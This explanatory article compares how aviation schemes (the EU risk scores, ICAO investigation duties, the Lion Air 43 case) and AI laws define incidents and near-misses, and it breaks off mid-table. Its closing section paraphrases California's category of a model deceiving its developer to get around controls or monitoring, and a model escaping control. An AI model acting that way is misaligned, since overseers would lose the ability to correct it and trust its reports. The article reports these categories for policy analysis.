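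The E0 score depends on the assessor choosing a modest accident. Someone might argue that a fall from the ceiling could have killed one of the crew, which would make the letter I. If only luck prevented the death, the score would be I1, which also has a value of 1,000, so the choice of accident doesn't change the value in this case.

Another assessor might be more worried about the aircraft than the people in the galley, and choose "aircraft upset" with more than 100 possible deaths. The autopilot stayed engaged and the aircraft was undamaged, so its design arguably stopped it from going out of control. If all the later barriers remained, the total would be 17 and the score X9. The event's value would then be 0.001, a millionth of the first assessor's, even though the imagined accident is worse.

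That would be a poor choice because a loss of control was never likely, but the Commission's wording could be read as allowing it. The Commission asks for the "worst likely" accident in one place and the "most likely type of accident" in another. An event's most likely accident may be a fractured bone while its worst is a crash. An instruction to score both and keep the higher value would prevent the problem, but the Commission does not give one.

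### Air Canada 759

Some dangerous events do not fit the ten accident types. On the night of 7 July 2017, the crew of Air Canada flight 759, an Airbus A320 landing at San Francisco, lined up with a taxiway beside their runway. Four airliners were on the taxiway, waiting to take off. The crew abandoned the landing when already low over the waiting aircraft, avoiding a collision that could have killed hundreds of people.

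American officials do not use the ERCS, but the event is a good test of its categories. The European Commission limits the seemingly obvious category, "collision on runway", to runways and other designated landing areas, which do not include a taxiway. "Airborne collision" requires both aircraft to be in the air, and EASA explicitly excludes a loss of separation with an aircraft on the ground.

"Ground damage" covers taxiways, but only damage from operating aircraft on the ground, and the A320 was still flying. The highest severity letter in this category is M, for 2 to 19 deaths. That may be high enough for a tug striking a wing, but it is too low for an airliner landing on other airliners full of passengers and fuel.

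"Obstacle collision in flight" is probably the best fit. The Commission's examples of obstacles are fixed or tethered, such as buildings, trees and cables, but an assessor could reasonably treat the tail of a waiting airliner as an obstacle too. If the crew's climb counts as a late recovery, the event scores X1, with a value of 100,000.

An assessor who chose "ground damage" would get M1, which has a value of 10,000. The low-energy barrier also applies to that type, and if the assessor counted it as remaining, the total would be 3 and the score M2. That would lower the value to 1,000, the same as for the broken ankle, and change the colour from red to yellow. Calling an airliner at landing speed a low-energy hazard would be hard to defend, but the result shows how much can depend on choosing the right type.

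Even the sensible choice would put the event in statistics on collisions with obstacles, alongside aircraft that nearly hit power lines, where an analyst looking for runway safety problems might never see it. The Commission could fix this by extending "collision on runway" to aircraft that land, or nearly land, on a taxiway.

The limit on excursions is also too low for the worst cases. An excursion cannot score higher than S, which covers 20 to 100 deaths, but 179 people died in December 2024 when a Jeju Air Boeing 737 ran off the end of the runway at Muan in South Korea. This limit matters less than the one on ground damage, because S has half the value of X and the same colours.

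### The airline method behind the scheme

Airlines were already scoring events by the accident they might have become. An industry working group called Airline Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) had developed a method for this called Event Risk Classification (ERC). In its standard form, assessors place an event on a four-by-four grid, partly by rating how effective the barriers were.

According to ICAO's *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (2021), the ERCS follows the core principles of the airline method. Assessors rate individual events, estimate probability from the barrier that stopped the event and those that remained, and score the risk instead of the actual outcome. The ERCS adds the accident types and common rules for choosing the letter and the number.

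A single airline can manage without such detailed rules, because the same few people may score all its events. A European database combines scores from many national authorities, whose staff may never have met. The eight barriers at least let another assessor see which step of the reasoning to question.

Pelchen-Medwed notes that the ERCS is mandatory only for the authorities that handle occurrence reports under European law. Airlines can continue to use the ARMS method and air traffic service providers can continue to use the RAT, but the regulator must then produce an ERCS score.

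### Converting scores from other methods

Regulators can score the event again or convert the existing result. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) sets out a direct conversion that they must use when converting a result from the standard ARMS grid or an overall class from the RAT. For results from other methods, they may choose their own procedure, as long as it gives an equivalent score.

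Regulators derive the letter from the occurrence category and the aircraft's weight group, if the report contains both and the category matches one of the ten accident types. They derive the number from the ARMS rating for barrier effectiveness or the overall RAT class.

The European Commission explains that investigators using the RAT determine severity by assessing the defences, which is close to what the ERCS calls probability. A RAT severity class therefore becomes the number in the ERCS, not the letter. The RAT has no equivalent of ERCS severity, so regulators need the aircraft's weight to determine the letter.

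The letters A and E have almost opposite meanings in the RAT and the ERCS. In the RAT, A is a serious incident and E is an event with no safety effect. In the ERCS, A means that there was no likelihood of an accident, and E is an accident that injures people or causes minor damage. Copying an A from the RAT into an ERCS record would therefore classify a serious incident, such as a near collision, as an event with no risk.

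The direct conversion covers RAT classes A, B, C and E, but not class D, in which the severity is undetermined. Technical failures of air traffic systems have no conversion either. If a provider has calculated only the ground score, the regulator has to match its findings to the ERCS barriers by hand instead.

Conversion also loses detail because the RAT has only four classes, while the ERCS has ten numbers. Converted scores still partly reflect distance and closing speed, which count in the RAT but not in the ERCS barrier model. Two regulators could therefore give the same encounter different numbers if one converted the RAT class and the other counted barriers. EASA has to review the conversion procedures regularly, and one obvious way would be to compare the two approaches on the same events.

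### Use since January 2023

The ERCS became mandatory for regulators on 1 January 2023. The *Annual Safety Review 2025* covers the first two years, during which the European Central Repository collected about 690,000 occurrence records. By April 2025, regulators had scored 46 per cent of them, marked another 13 per cent as "pending" and left the rest blank. Of the 87,391 pending records, 83,512 were the responsibility of a single country, which EASA does not name.

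Only 28 per cent of the records had both a score and an accident type. European law requires the score but not the type, although an assessor normally has to choose a type to work out the score. EASA needs both to compare accident types, so its comparisons leave out nearly three quarters of the records.

Most of the eight commonest scores were for well-controlled risks of a major disaster:

| Score | Records in 2023–2024 |
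|---|---|
| X9 | 54,851 |
| X5 | 38,606 |
| X7 | 30,582 |
| A0 | 27,471 |
| X6 | 21,191 |
| M7 | 15,117 |
| X4 | 12,952 |
| X8 | 9,244 |

Scores from X5 to X9 make up nearly half of all scored records. An airliner with a minor fault can easily fall into this group, because a crash could kill more than 100 people but many barriers against one remain.

For each area of aviation, EASA adds up the scores' numerical values for each accident type and shows the total beside the number of occurrences. In air traffic services, 3,786 of the 9,533 records with both a score and a type concerned airborne collisions, which also had the highest total risk. Potential terrain collisions had the third-highest total risk with 289 records. Ground damage, aircraft upset and other injuries each had more records but a lower total risk.

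Airports and ground handling show the same effect. Ground damage had the most records, 22,829, but was only the third largest risk. Runway collisions came fourth with 1,173 records. A ranking by number of reports would have put them much lower, even though a single runway collision can kill more people than years of ground damage.

EASA also found scores that look wrong. About one in five scored accidents and serious incidents had a green score, though EASA expects none to. Regulators gave a score of X3 or X4 to 1,555 occurrences that were classified in the same records as having no safety effect. About 150 records contained more than one ERCS score.

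Some accidents may have been rated green because assessors scored an imagined, worse accident instead of the one that happened, as in the X9 score for the broken ankle. If they had scored the actual accident, the number would have been 0, and no score from E0 to X0 is green. Other green accidents may be errors, or events wrongly labelled as accidents.

Pelchen-Medwed proposes that investigation authorities screen for serious incidents by looking first at red scores and those at the upper end of yellow. They could use the regulator's scores or calculate their own, and each country would decide which score takes precedence. This screening would find the pass over Austria, which scored X3, but would miss any serious incident that a regulator had wrongly scored green.

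EASA published a newer edition, *ASR 2026*, on 26 October 2026. It analyses safety in 2025 and compares it with the previous ten years.

### Barriers that nobody tested

Assessors have to judge barriers that were never tested. If a controller corrects a level error early, nobody finds out whether the cockpit warning would have worked or whether the pilots would have seen the other aircraft. The European Commission lets assessors mark such barriers as "remaining assumed", and they count as much as confirmed ones.

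This assumption can greatly change the result. With every later barrier remaining, the corrected level error scores X4, worth 100. If the airliner's transponder had failed, the cockpit warning could not have worked, so the total would fall from 7 to 4 and the score would become X2, worth 10,000. An assessor who did not know about the transponder would understate the risk by a factor of 100.

Luck is even harder to assess. When a cockpit warning stops the level error, one of the five points behind the X3 score is for protections, a barrier that includes providence, or luck. A stricter assessor could argue that nobody should count on luck and leave that point out. The total would fall to 4, changing the score to X2 and the event from yellow to red.

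Assessors can also mark a barrier as "failed assumed" when they have little or no information. Cautious and optimistic assessors may therefore give the same incomplete report very different scores. Under the RAT, a poorly documented event would fall in class D, but an ERCS score does not show whether the assessor knew or only assumed that the barriers remained. Recording the share of the total that comes from assumed barriers would give readers a similar warning.

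### Weights and probabilities

The Commission does not explain how it chose the barrier weights. Their order is plausible, since a working collision warning is more dependable than a pilot spotting the other aircraft at the last second. But the scheme gives an event stopped by a warning a hundredth of the value of one stopped by a late manoeuvre, and the regulation offers no evidence for that ratio.

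EASA's figures allow a rough check of whether the scores' values are true probabilities. X0 is a disaster that happened, and X3 has a thousandth of its value. If these were probabilities, one in every thousand X3 events would become an accident that could kill more than 100 people. Regulators gave that score to 4,790 records in 2023 and 2024, which would imply nearly five such accidents in two years. The X4 and X5 records would add almost two more. This estimate excludes higher scores and unscored records.

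Europe had no airliner crash with more than 100 deaths in either year. Either assessors give X3 and X4 too readily, or the values overstate the chance of an accident. The Commission calls the values "risk magnitude" and does not present them as probabilities, so the scheme may still be useful for ranking events. But a total is not a forecast of deaths, and EASA says its analysis does not predict future risks.

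Researchers could get better evidence for the weights by looking at many occurrences in which the first barriers failed and counting how often each later barrier stopped the event. They would need complete barrier records for accidents as well as incidents, because a barrier's failures are most visible in accidents. Accidents with many deaths are rare, so the estimates for the last few barriers would remain uncertain.

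### Adding up the values

Because the values rise tenfold with each step, a few high scores can account for most of a total. All 54,851 records scored X9 add up to about 55, less than a single X4. Four events scored X1 add up to more than all 38,606 records scored X5.

This is partly deliberate, because otherwise thousands of trivial reports could hide a handful of near disasters. But it makes the totals sensitive to individual judgements. In an accident type with few serious events, the ranking could depend on whether one assessor records a late recovery or a response to a warning.

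The totals also depend on what people report. Among airport and ground handling occurrences, fire, smoke and pressurisation rose from fifth in the previous review to first in the 2025 review. EASA links this to some countries reporting many more batteries and other dangerous goods in checked luggage in 2024. Passengers may have packed more batteries, staff may have found more of them, or more of the finds may have reached the database.

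EASA regards a large number of reports as a possible sign of a good safety culture, so a country could appear riskier because its staff had become more willing to report. Dividing the total by the number of flights would correct for traffic but not for changes in reporting. The scheme is therefore more reliable for deciding which reports to read first than for showing whether flying has become safer.

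The European Commission required each member state to report on its use of the ERCS by 31 March 2026 and every five years after that. EASA reviews the reports and can consult the network of safety analysts that helped develop the scheme. The Commission did not ask countries to have different assessors score the same events independently, a test that would show how much the results depend on the assessor.

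## Which events must be reported and investigated

Regulators and air traffic service providers use ERCS and RAT scores to decide which events to deal with first. Changing an ERCS score from X3 to X4, for example, lowers the event's priority. The duty to open a safety investigation depends instead on the event's category under Annex 13. States must investigate accidents and most serious incidents, but they don't have to investigate ordinary incidents, so an official who reclassifies a serious incident as an incident removes any duty to investigate it.

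### What ICAO requires

These are the duties that ICAO places on the state where an event happened:

| Event | Duty |
|---|---|
| Accident | Must investigate, whatever the aircraft's weight |
| Serious incident, aircraft over 2,250 kg | Must investigate |
| Serious incident, aircraft of 2,250 kg or less | Should investigate, but this is only a recommendation |
| Any other incident | May investigate |

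The limit applies to an aircraft's maximum certified takeoff weight, so an almost empty airliner still counts as heavy. It exempts most four-seat private aircraft but no airliners. ICAO added the duty to investigate serious incidents involving heavier aircraft only in November 2010, 16 years after it created the serious incident category.

IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) leaves out these distinctions and describes the state as investigating any "accident or incident". Read literally, this would require the state to investigate every misheard radio call that could affect safety.

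A state that opens an investigation, even into an ordinary incident, must publish a final report, within twelve months if possible. If the report takes longer, the state must publish a statement on each anniversary of the event, describing its progress and any safety issues it has found. If it sends a safety recommendation to another state, that state has 90 days to reply with what it has done or plans to do, or with its reasons for doing nothing.

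### Notifying other states

After the pass over Austria, the Austrian authority would have to notify Ireland, Turkey, ICAO and the states responsible for the design and manufacture of the two aircraft. ICAO asks for notification only when an aircraft is over 2,250 kg or is a jet. The duty to notify covers accidents, serious incidents and any other incident the state is going to investigate.

Each notification begins with the code ACCID for an accident, SINCID for a serious incident or INCID for an incident. ICAO does not let officials delay the notification until their information is complete, so they have to choose a category at once, often before they have seen a recording or spoken to the crew.

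Austria might not know about the event at first, since both aircraft flew on and landed elsewhere. In that case Ireland or Turkey would have to notify Austria and the states of design and manufacture.

If Austria knew about the event but neither investigated it nor delegated the investigation, Ireland could ask in writing to take over. If Austria agreed, or did not answer within 30 days, ICAO recommends that Ireland investigate with the information it has. ICAO notes that this does not necessarily give Ireland access to evidence in Austria, including the controller and the radar recordings. Without that access, Ireland would have the Airbus and its crew but little evidence of why the controller overlooked the Boeing.

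Over the high seas, the state where the aircraft is registered must conduct any necessary investigation. ICAO does not say which state should lead when two aircraft from different countries are involved.

### Investigations in the European Union

The European Union requires its members to investigate every accident and serious incident on their territory if the aircraft falls under the Union's main aviation safety law, which covers most civil aircraft. National law applies to other aircraft, including many historic and home-built ones. Authorities may also investigate an ordinary incident if they expect to learn from it.

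Since 2018, authorities have been able to choose not to investigate an event involving a manned aircraft of 2,250 kg or less, or a drone that needs no certificate or declaration, if nobody was killed or seriously injured. When deciding, they must consider what lessons they would expect from an investigation.

For serious incidents involving light aircraft, this discretion is almost always available, because a serious injury would normally have made the event an accident. The rule has much the same effect for these incidents as ICAO's recommendation, but for accidents it is weaker than ICAO's Standard. If a private pilot lands so hard that the wing needs major repair, and nobody is hurt, ICAO requires an investigation and the European Union does not.

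Anyone involved in an accident or serious incident who knows about it must notify, without delay, the investigation authority of the state where it happened. Those involved include the crew, controllers, airline, manufacturer, mechanics and the regulator's staff. After the pass over Austria, the Irish captain had to notify the Austrian authority even if the controller also did.

The captain has to recognise a serious incident to know that the duty to report applies. The European Union gives a list of examples that closely follows ICAO's, but describes them as "likely to be" serious incidents, where ICAO says "may be". The first example is a near collision that required an avoidance manoeuvre, so a captain who has just followed a cockpit collision warning should report the event.

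### Occurrence reports

Regulation 376/2014 sets up a second European reporting system, which covers far more events and applies whether or not anyone recognises an event as a serious incident. The reports go to employers and regulators.

A separate regulation from 2015 lists the kinds of occurrence that pilots, controllers, mechanics and other aviation staff must report, according to EASA's *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?*. Staff can report anything else voluntarily, and the European Union intends these voluntary reports to complement the mandatory ones. For example, a mechanic's report that two connectors are easy to confuse may be useful even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

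According to the European Parliament, people who must report an occurrence have to do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless exceptional circumstances prevent this. Their employer then has 72 hours to pass a mandatory report to the regulator.

The employer must also analyse the occurrence. If it finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the regulator preliminary results within 30 days of the original report and, in principle, final results within three months. A review of the regulation, published by EU Monitor, found no evidence that organisations generally miss the 30-day deadline, although many in the industry consider it too short.

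This internal analysis is not a safety investigation. The employer may be examining its own mistakes, and it doesn't have to publish the result.

One aim of Regulation 376/2014 is to protect reporters and other people named in reports, according to its entry in SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference. National databases must not contain these people's personal details, and employers must follow the just culture principle when dealing with staff whose reports reveal a mistake.

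Regulators add the ERCS score to these reports. They must also pass information about high-risk safety issues to EASA, which may use it to plan safety measures or act on it immediately. A high score can therefore lead to action by the regulator rather than by an independent investigation authority.

### Five events compared

The duties in this table assume that each event happened in the European Union:

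| Event | Annex 13 category | ICAO | European Union | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cabin crew member on an airliner breaks an ankle in turbulence | Accident | Must investigate | Must investigate | ERCS E0, yellow |
| The pass over Austria | Serious incident, on the stricter reading | Must investigate | Must investigate | ERCS X3, yellow; RAT class A |
| An airliner climbs past its assigned level, and the controller corrects it early | Incident | May investigate | May investigate | ERCS X4, yellow |
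| Two four-seat aircraft of 1,200 kg each miss each other only by luck | Serious incident | Should investigate | May decline | ERCS M1, red |
| At night, controllers lose radio contact with a sector for 72 seconds, with no aircraft in conflict | Incident | May investigate | May investigate | RAT class A |

The authority must investigate the event that caused the broken ankle but may decline to investigate the one involving the two light aircraft, even though the latter has a red score with ten times the value. The radio failure and the pass over Austria are both in class A, but the radio failure is an ordinary incident under ICAO's test because, with no aircraft in conflict, there was no credible accident.

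These differences exist because airline passengers cannot judge their risks as well as private pilots can, and because light aircraft have so many mishaps that investigating them all would leave less time for airliners. An authority can also keep the ankle investigation short. But the table shows why a score should not be treated as a decision about whether to investigate.

ICAO's list of serious incidents includes runway incursions graded A on its runway scale. This is the closest ICAO comes to tying a category to a grade, but the grade is only guidance.

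### The American list

The United States relies less on judgement. Under Part 830 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the operator of an aircraft must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of any event on a list of serious incidents. The list includes:

- a malfunction or failure of the flight controls;
- a crew member who is too ill or injured to perform normal duties;
- a fire in flight;
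- a turbine engine failure in which debris escapes other than through the exhaust;
- the loss of information from more than half of certain cockpit displays;
- damage to other people's property estimated at more than $25,000;
- an airliner landing on or taking off from a taxiway or the wrong runway;
- a runway incursion involving an airliner in which someone has to act immediately to avoid a collision.

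An airline's duty manager can apply most of this list without estimating the probability of an accident. The near collision at Austin matches the last entry, regardless of how much luck was involved. Cockpit collision warnings are one exception. For aircraft on an instrument flight plan, operators must report a warning only if the crew had to follow it to avert a "substantial risk" of collision, which is close to the judgement that ICAO asks for.

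A fixed list also has gaps. ICAO's examples include fuel shortages that lead a pilot to declare an emergency, and smoke in the cabin. Neither is on the American list, so they must be reported only if they lead to an event that is. ICAO's general definition avoids these gaps but leads to more disagreement about individual events.

The American list specifies which events operators must notify the NTSB about, but it does not require the NTSB to investigate each one fully. Operators must file a written report within ten days of an accident. For a listed incident, they must file one only if the NTSB asks for it.

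### Lion Air flight 43

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX with a serious fault flew from Denpasar to Jakarta as flight 43 and landed safely. The next morning the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with the same fault and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian investigation authority, covers both flights.

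The trouble had begun on 26 October, when warnings about the speed and altitude readings appeared on the captain's display during a flight from China. The warnings returned, and on 28 October mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The replacement's readings were off by 21 degrees, and the test after installation did not reveal the error.

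The false reading made the left control column shake throughout flight 43, a warning that the aircraft is about to stall. The speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The false reading also triggered MCAS, an automatic system new to the 737 MAX, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew stopped it by switching off the electric motor that moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and continued to Jakarta.

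After landing, the crew reported some of the malfunctions, but not that the control column had been shaking or that they had switched off the stabiliser motor. They could not report a disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, because the alert for it was not available on the aircraft. According to KNKT, mechanics could have fixed the reported problem only by following the procedure for such a disagreement.

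The Jakarta Post (2018) wrote that engineers did several checks before the aircraft flew again. It also quoted an Indonesian investigator who thought the aircraft was unairworthy with its control column shaking and flight 43 should not have continued. Lion Air's president director disputed this, saying staff had checked the aircraft's airworthiness before it left Denpasar.

#### How flight 43 should have been classified

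Flight 43 matches two of ICAO's examples of serious incidents: several malfunctions that seriously affect the operation of an aircraft, and system failures that cause or could cause difficulty in controlling it. It was not an accident, because nobody was hurt and the aircraft had no structural damage.

ICAO's two-question test did not exist until 2020, but it gives the same answer. A crash was a credible outcome. The crew's defence was finding the right switch, although KNKT notes that neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. ICAO asks what would have happened if that defence had also failed, and little remained behind it except the pilots' ability to keep pulling against the system. That shortage of remaining defences matters even though an assessor could argue that the aircraft was under control once the crew had used the switch.

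Flight 43 was a serious incident involving a 737, which weighs far more than 2,250 kg, so ICAO's rules required an investigation. Indonesia would also have had to notify the United States, where Boeing designed and built the aircraft. The United States could then have appointed a representative, with advisers from Boeing.

However, an event's category depends on what people report, and anyone who classified this one that night from the crew's report alone would have thought it much less serious. The crew reported that speed and altitude readings disagreed, a nuisance that pilots have a checklist for. They left out that the control column had shaken for the whole flight and that the nose had kept dropping, the two facts that best showed how close they had come to losing control.

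#### What an investigation could have found

The flight data recorder contained most of what investigators would have needed, including the repeated nose-down commands and the readings from both sensors. KNKT later used data from flight 43 in its report on the crash. Investigators who saw that one bad sensor could trigger MCAS would have had good reason to ask why the system relied on a single sensor and why pilots had not been told. KNKT eventually concluded that the design and certification of MCAS were inadequate.

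They would also have had to secure the evidence. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reported, from an advance copy of the findings, that 31 pages were missing from the aircraft's October maintenance logs. According to the findings, Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults.

An investigation would not necessarily have prevented the crash. The flights were only one night apart, and reading out a recorder and interpreting its data usually takes longer than that. Investigators also don't decide whether an aircraft is fit to fly. However, ICAO requires the state to keep custody of an aircraft for as long as the investigation needs it. That might have kept this one on the ground, but only if somebody had recognised the event as serious and told the authority within hours.

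A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, also after a false angle-of-attack reading. By then a full investigation of flight 610, which killed 189 people, had been under way for more than four months, and the American regulator had issued an emergency directive, but these steps did not prevent the second crash. The strongest reason to investigate events like flight 43 is that the slow process of finding and fixing a fault can start before anyone has died.

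### Do states investigate too few serious incidents?

In November 2022, Australia's ATSB presented a paper on classifying serious incidents to a group of Asia-Pacific accident investigators in Bangkok. It cited a suggestion that states worldwide investigate too few serious incidents. That suggestion was based on the proportion of investigation reports held by ICAO that concern serious incidents rather than accidents.

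The ATSB gave no figures and did not say who had made the suggestion. The proportion would also be weak evidence on its own, because it leaves out the serious incidents that nobody investigated. Suppose one country has 10 accidents and 40 serious incidents in a year, and investigates all the accidents and 10 of the serious incidents. Half of its reports concern serious incidents, but it left 30 serious incidents uninvestigated. If another country has 10 accidents and 2 serious incidents and investigates them all, only one-sixth of its reports concern serious incidents, even though it missed none.

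ICAO's collection is also incomplete. States have to send ICAO their final reports only for aircraft over 5,700 kg, so many reports on smaller aircraft may be missing. The suggestion is still plausible, because near collisions are much more common than collisions, and a complete set of investigations would probably include many of them.

The ATSB asked the other investigators to use ICAO's test and explained how with four worked examples, but it did not propose a change to Annex 13. It also said that from 2023, Australia would require operators to report every kind of event on ICAO's list to the ATSB. This removes one source of error, because operators no longer have to judge whether an event was serious before reporting it. The requirement would have helped with flight 43 only if the crew had reported everything that happened.

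#### Reasons to choose the lower category

The authority that classifies an event is often the one that would have to investigate it. If a small authority has three investigators and is already working on a crash, classifying a near collision as an incident rather than a serious incident saves it months of work. Airlines and governments may also prefer the milder label. An official can choose that label in good faith, because the phrase "high probability" leaves room for judgment.

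There can also be pressure to upgrade an event, as in the Bratislava case, which an authority raised to "serious incident" to draw attention to a problem. But an authority can investigate an ordinary incident without reclassifying it, so it has to change the category only when it wants to avoid investigating a serious incident.

Investigators can reasonably argue that they should choose which events to investigate, because their time is limited and they may learn nothing from the twentieth investigation of a familiar kind of event. They could instead study an unusual failure in a new aircraft type, even if it never came close to causing an accident. The European Union accepts this argument for light aircraft and small drones.

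The argument is better suited to deciding how much to investigate an event than how to classify it. Authorities can already limit an investigation to what they expect to learn, as Britain's does with its record-only investigations. If an authority classifies a near collision correctly but publishes only a three-page report, other people can read it and object that it is inadequate. If the authority classifies the same event as an ordinary incident, there may be no public report for them to challenge.

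As a safeguard, authorities could publish a list of the airliner events they considered and classed as ordinary incidents, with a sentence explaining each decision. In Europe, they could begin with events that regulators had scored red. This would take far less work than investigating them all, and it would show whether an authority classified events less severely in years when it was short of staff.

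### What Amendment 20 changes

ICAO's council adopted the latest amendment to Annex 13 on 27 March 2026. The amendment addresses investigations that states stop, or conduct when they have an interest in the result. ICAO acted after several accidents with suspected links to unlawful interference, a term that covers deliberate attacks on aircraft. Some states had ended their safety investigations or handed them to other bodies, and the final reports came late or never appeared.

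The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) describes the text that went to ICAO's council. It has these main parts:

- A new note makes clear that a state must complete its safety investigation and publish a final report even if the accident involved unlawful interference.
- New guidance encourages a state with a possible conflict of interest to delegate the investigation to another state or a regional organisation, or to invite ICAO to observe.
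- Investigators will have a right to "all evidential material" instead of "all available evidential material", because some authorities could use the word "available" as an excuse to withhold sensitive data.
- States will no longer have to send ICAO a preliminary data report.
- States will have to send ICAO their final reports for aircraft over 2,250 kg, instead of 5,700 kg.

The change to the wording on evidence is the firmest of the measures on independence because it amends a binding Standard. The measures on conflicts of interest are much softer. If a state's own forces shoot down an airliner over its territory, that state remains responsible for the investigation. ICAO will encourage it to let someone else lead, but only through non-binding guidance in an attachment. A government with something to hide is the least likely to follow that guidance, though it may still give other states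 and the victims' families a recognised benchmark to hold the government to.

ICAO probably could not have gone much further, because the Chicago Convention gives the inquiry into a fatal accident to the state where it happened, and an annex cannot override the convention.

The European Commission lists no changes to the definitions of an accident, a serious incident or an incident, or to the duty to investigate each of them. It expects that the European Union will probably not need to change its own law. When the amendment takes effect in November 2028, states will be as free as they are now to decide whether an event carried a high probability of an accident.

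The lower weight limit for final reports could still help answer Australia's question. ICAO would receive more reports on serious incidents involving smaller aircraft, so it could compare countries more fairly. But it would not know how many serious incidents states had classed as something else.

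## How AI laws and reporting schemes define incidents and near-misses

In aviation, a serious incident is an event that nearly became an accident. The European Union's AI Act uses the same term for an event that has already caused harm, so it is more like an aviation accident. Most official categories for AI events also depend on harm, and hardly any depend on how close a harmless event came to causing it.

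### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions in May 2024 in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human, labour or intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

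The 2024 paper also defines serious versions of both terms:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI incident | Harm happened |
| Serious AI incident | Someone died, or there was serious harm to health, rights, property, communities or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI hazard | An AI incident could plausibly follow |
| Serious AI hazard | A serious AI incident could plausibly follow |

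The OECD calls a hazard serious based on how bad the possible harm is, regardless of how close it came to happening. A fault that makes hospital software recommend ten times the right dose of a drug is a serious hazard whether a nurse notices with the syringe already in hand or an engineer finds it before the hospital installs the software. ICAO's test would separate the two cases, because almost no defences remained in the first.

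The definitions are meant for statistics and policy, and nobody has to report anything under them.

### Serious incidents in the EU's AI Act

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024. Under Article 3, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
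- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The third result can occur without physical harm, for example if recruitment software unlawfully rejects women. But at least one of the listed results must have occurred, so the tenfold dose that the nurse caught is not a serious incident, no matter how close the patient came to dying.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. They normally have 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate its own system. Until it has told the authority, it may not alter the system in a way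 that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

The authority can still learn of a near-miss through Article 20, which requires a provider to investigate the causes and inform the authority when it learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the tenfold dose revealed a fault that could recur, the provider might therefore have to report the fault, even though it would not have to report the event as a serious incident.

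In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template, announced in *AI Act* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins says the draft clarifies what makes an incident serious and how Article 73 fits with other reporting duties. The firm expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

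A separate duty already applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Under Article 55, these providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

The two kinds of report go to different bodies. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) points out that nobody has to combine the reports or publish them, and that the definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

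### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's law, Senate Bill 53, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online collection of AI legislation, a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

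1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

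A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without supervision, or escaping control.

The first three kinds of incident require harm. If thieves copy the weights of a dangerous model and the police recover them before anyone is hurt, the theft is not a critical safety incident. The fourth kind, deception by a model, requires no harm, which makes it the closest thing in these laws to a near-miss category. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, and other deception counts only if it shows an increase in risk. An event can show an increase in risk without coming close to causing harm, as when a model reveals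 a new and dangerous ability to deceive while every other safeguard still works.

New York's definition was originally broader. In the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the New York State Senate defined a "safety incident" as one of several kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The first kind listed involved a frontier model acting autonomously. An event could qualify without hurting or deceiving anyone.

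In 2026 the legislature replaced this definition with one that matches California's almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the change may make it easier for large developers to comply in both states. Under the new definition, New York will no longer require reports of many of the near-misses it first set out to cover.

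New York kept a shorter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office that will receive the reports has opened registration for large developers, and in November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

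### The duties compared

| | OECD | EU, high-risk systems | EU, models with systemic risk | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
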